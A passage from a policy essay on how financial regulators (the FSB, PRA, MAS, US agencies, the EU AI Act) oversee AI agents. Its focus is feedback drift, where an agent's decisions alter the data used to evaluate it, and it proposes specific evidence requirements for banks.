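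The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of major economies, consulted in 2026 on twelve sound practices for AI, which would not be binding. In its submission, GOLDAi credits the Board with recognising that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale, and that some actions may do irreparable damage. One of the Board's case studies describes an agent that proposes rules for detecting fraud. A bank's analysts review every rule before it is used. This limits policy change more tightly than any cap on how far the policy can move, since no rule takes effect without approval. But the approved rules still determine which frauds the bank finds and learns from, much as patrols determined which crimes the police recorded.

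In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover models that recalibrate dynamically, adjusting their own parameters as data arrive. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would cover AI agents and address monitoring and change management. Both leave the choice of suitable controls to firms and set no numerical limit on how much a model may change.

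| Text | Force | Feedback or drift it covers | Link to outcomes or risk | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Advice, and not for agentic AI | Changes in clients, data and markets | Comparison of outputs with outcomes | No fixed interval between reviews |
| OCC framework | Guide for examiners | Changes through updates, prompts and suppliers | Risk tiers based on consequences | Possible review after a material change |
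| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Biased outputs that affect later inputs | Performance monitoring for life | New assessment, unless the provider planned the change |
| FDA change plans | Authorised under law | Depends on the maker's test data | Tests fixed in advance | Only planned changes avoid a new review |
| RTS 6 | Law | Contribution to disorderly trading | Limits on orders | Review of material changes, yearly validation |

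### Are principles enough?

US commentators disagree about whether regulators should go beyond general principles. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that regulators already have much of what they need, and that examiners can use existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. According to Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, regulators have signalled a practical reason to wait, which is that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, but banks still have to face the risks.

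The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When one agent's output becomes another's input, it is harder to tell who is responsible for an error. The OCC's later framework partly addresses this by directing examiners to look at accountability, but it leaves banks to decide what to measure.

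In GOLDAi's submission, its founder, Sprung, argues that testing and monitoring govern only how an agent tends to behave, so a separate system should authorise each important action under fixed rules and keep a record that an auditor can replay. She discloses a commercial interest, including a pending patent. The proposal would stop an agent from exceeding its authority, and the records would help to trace its decisions. But it wouldn't detect self-induced drift, because every credit limit that pushed customers into default could have been properly authorised.

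Principles seem too weak on this point. A bank can honestly believe that it monitors its agent well while treating the default file as an independent record of its customers, and an examiner who hasn't thought about feedback would have no reason to object. But the wrong specific test could easily do harm. A minimum precision requirement would penalize the readmission model because its appointments worked, and the calibration result of van Amsterdam and colleagues suggests that a rule requiring models to stay calibrated could do the same. Regulators also couldn't demand random holdouts everywhere, because withholding a prediction might lead to a patient's death.

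Regulators could instead require specific evidence. A bank would have to explain how its agent's decisions might have changed the data used to judge the agent, and record each action's probability and the version of the agent that chose it. It would also have to keep a comparison group or explain why it has none, and state how far the agent may move from the approved version before another review. A small lender could meet these requirements with a simple log and a few random exceptions to the agent's decisions, while a large bank would need more. This would cost more than a dashboard, and it would still depend on examiners who could judge the answers.

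Detail alone wouldn't make such requirements binding. The US Treasury released a framework in February 2026 that contains 230 control objectives for AI in finance, and banks are free to ignore it. A requirement added to SR 26-2 wouldn't bind banks either, because the agencies have said they won't criticise a bank for not complying. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, has urged them to drop other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that her concern was mainly cyberattacks, but the same policies would also make it harder for an examiner to criticise a bank that had never checked whether its agent was causing the defaults it predicted.
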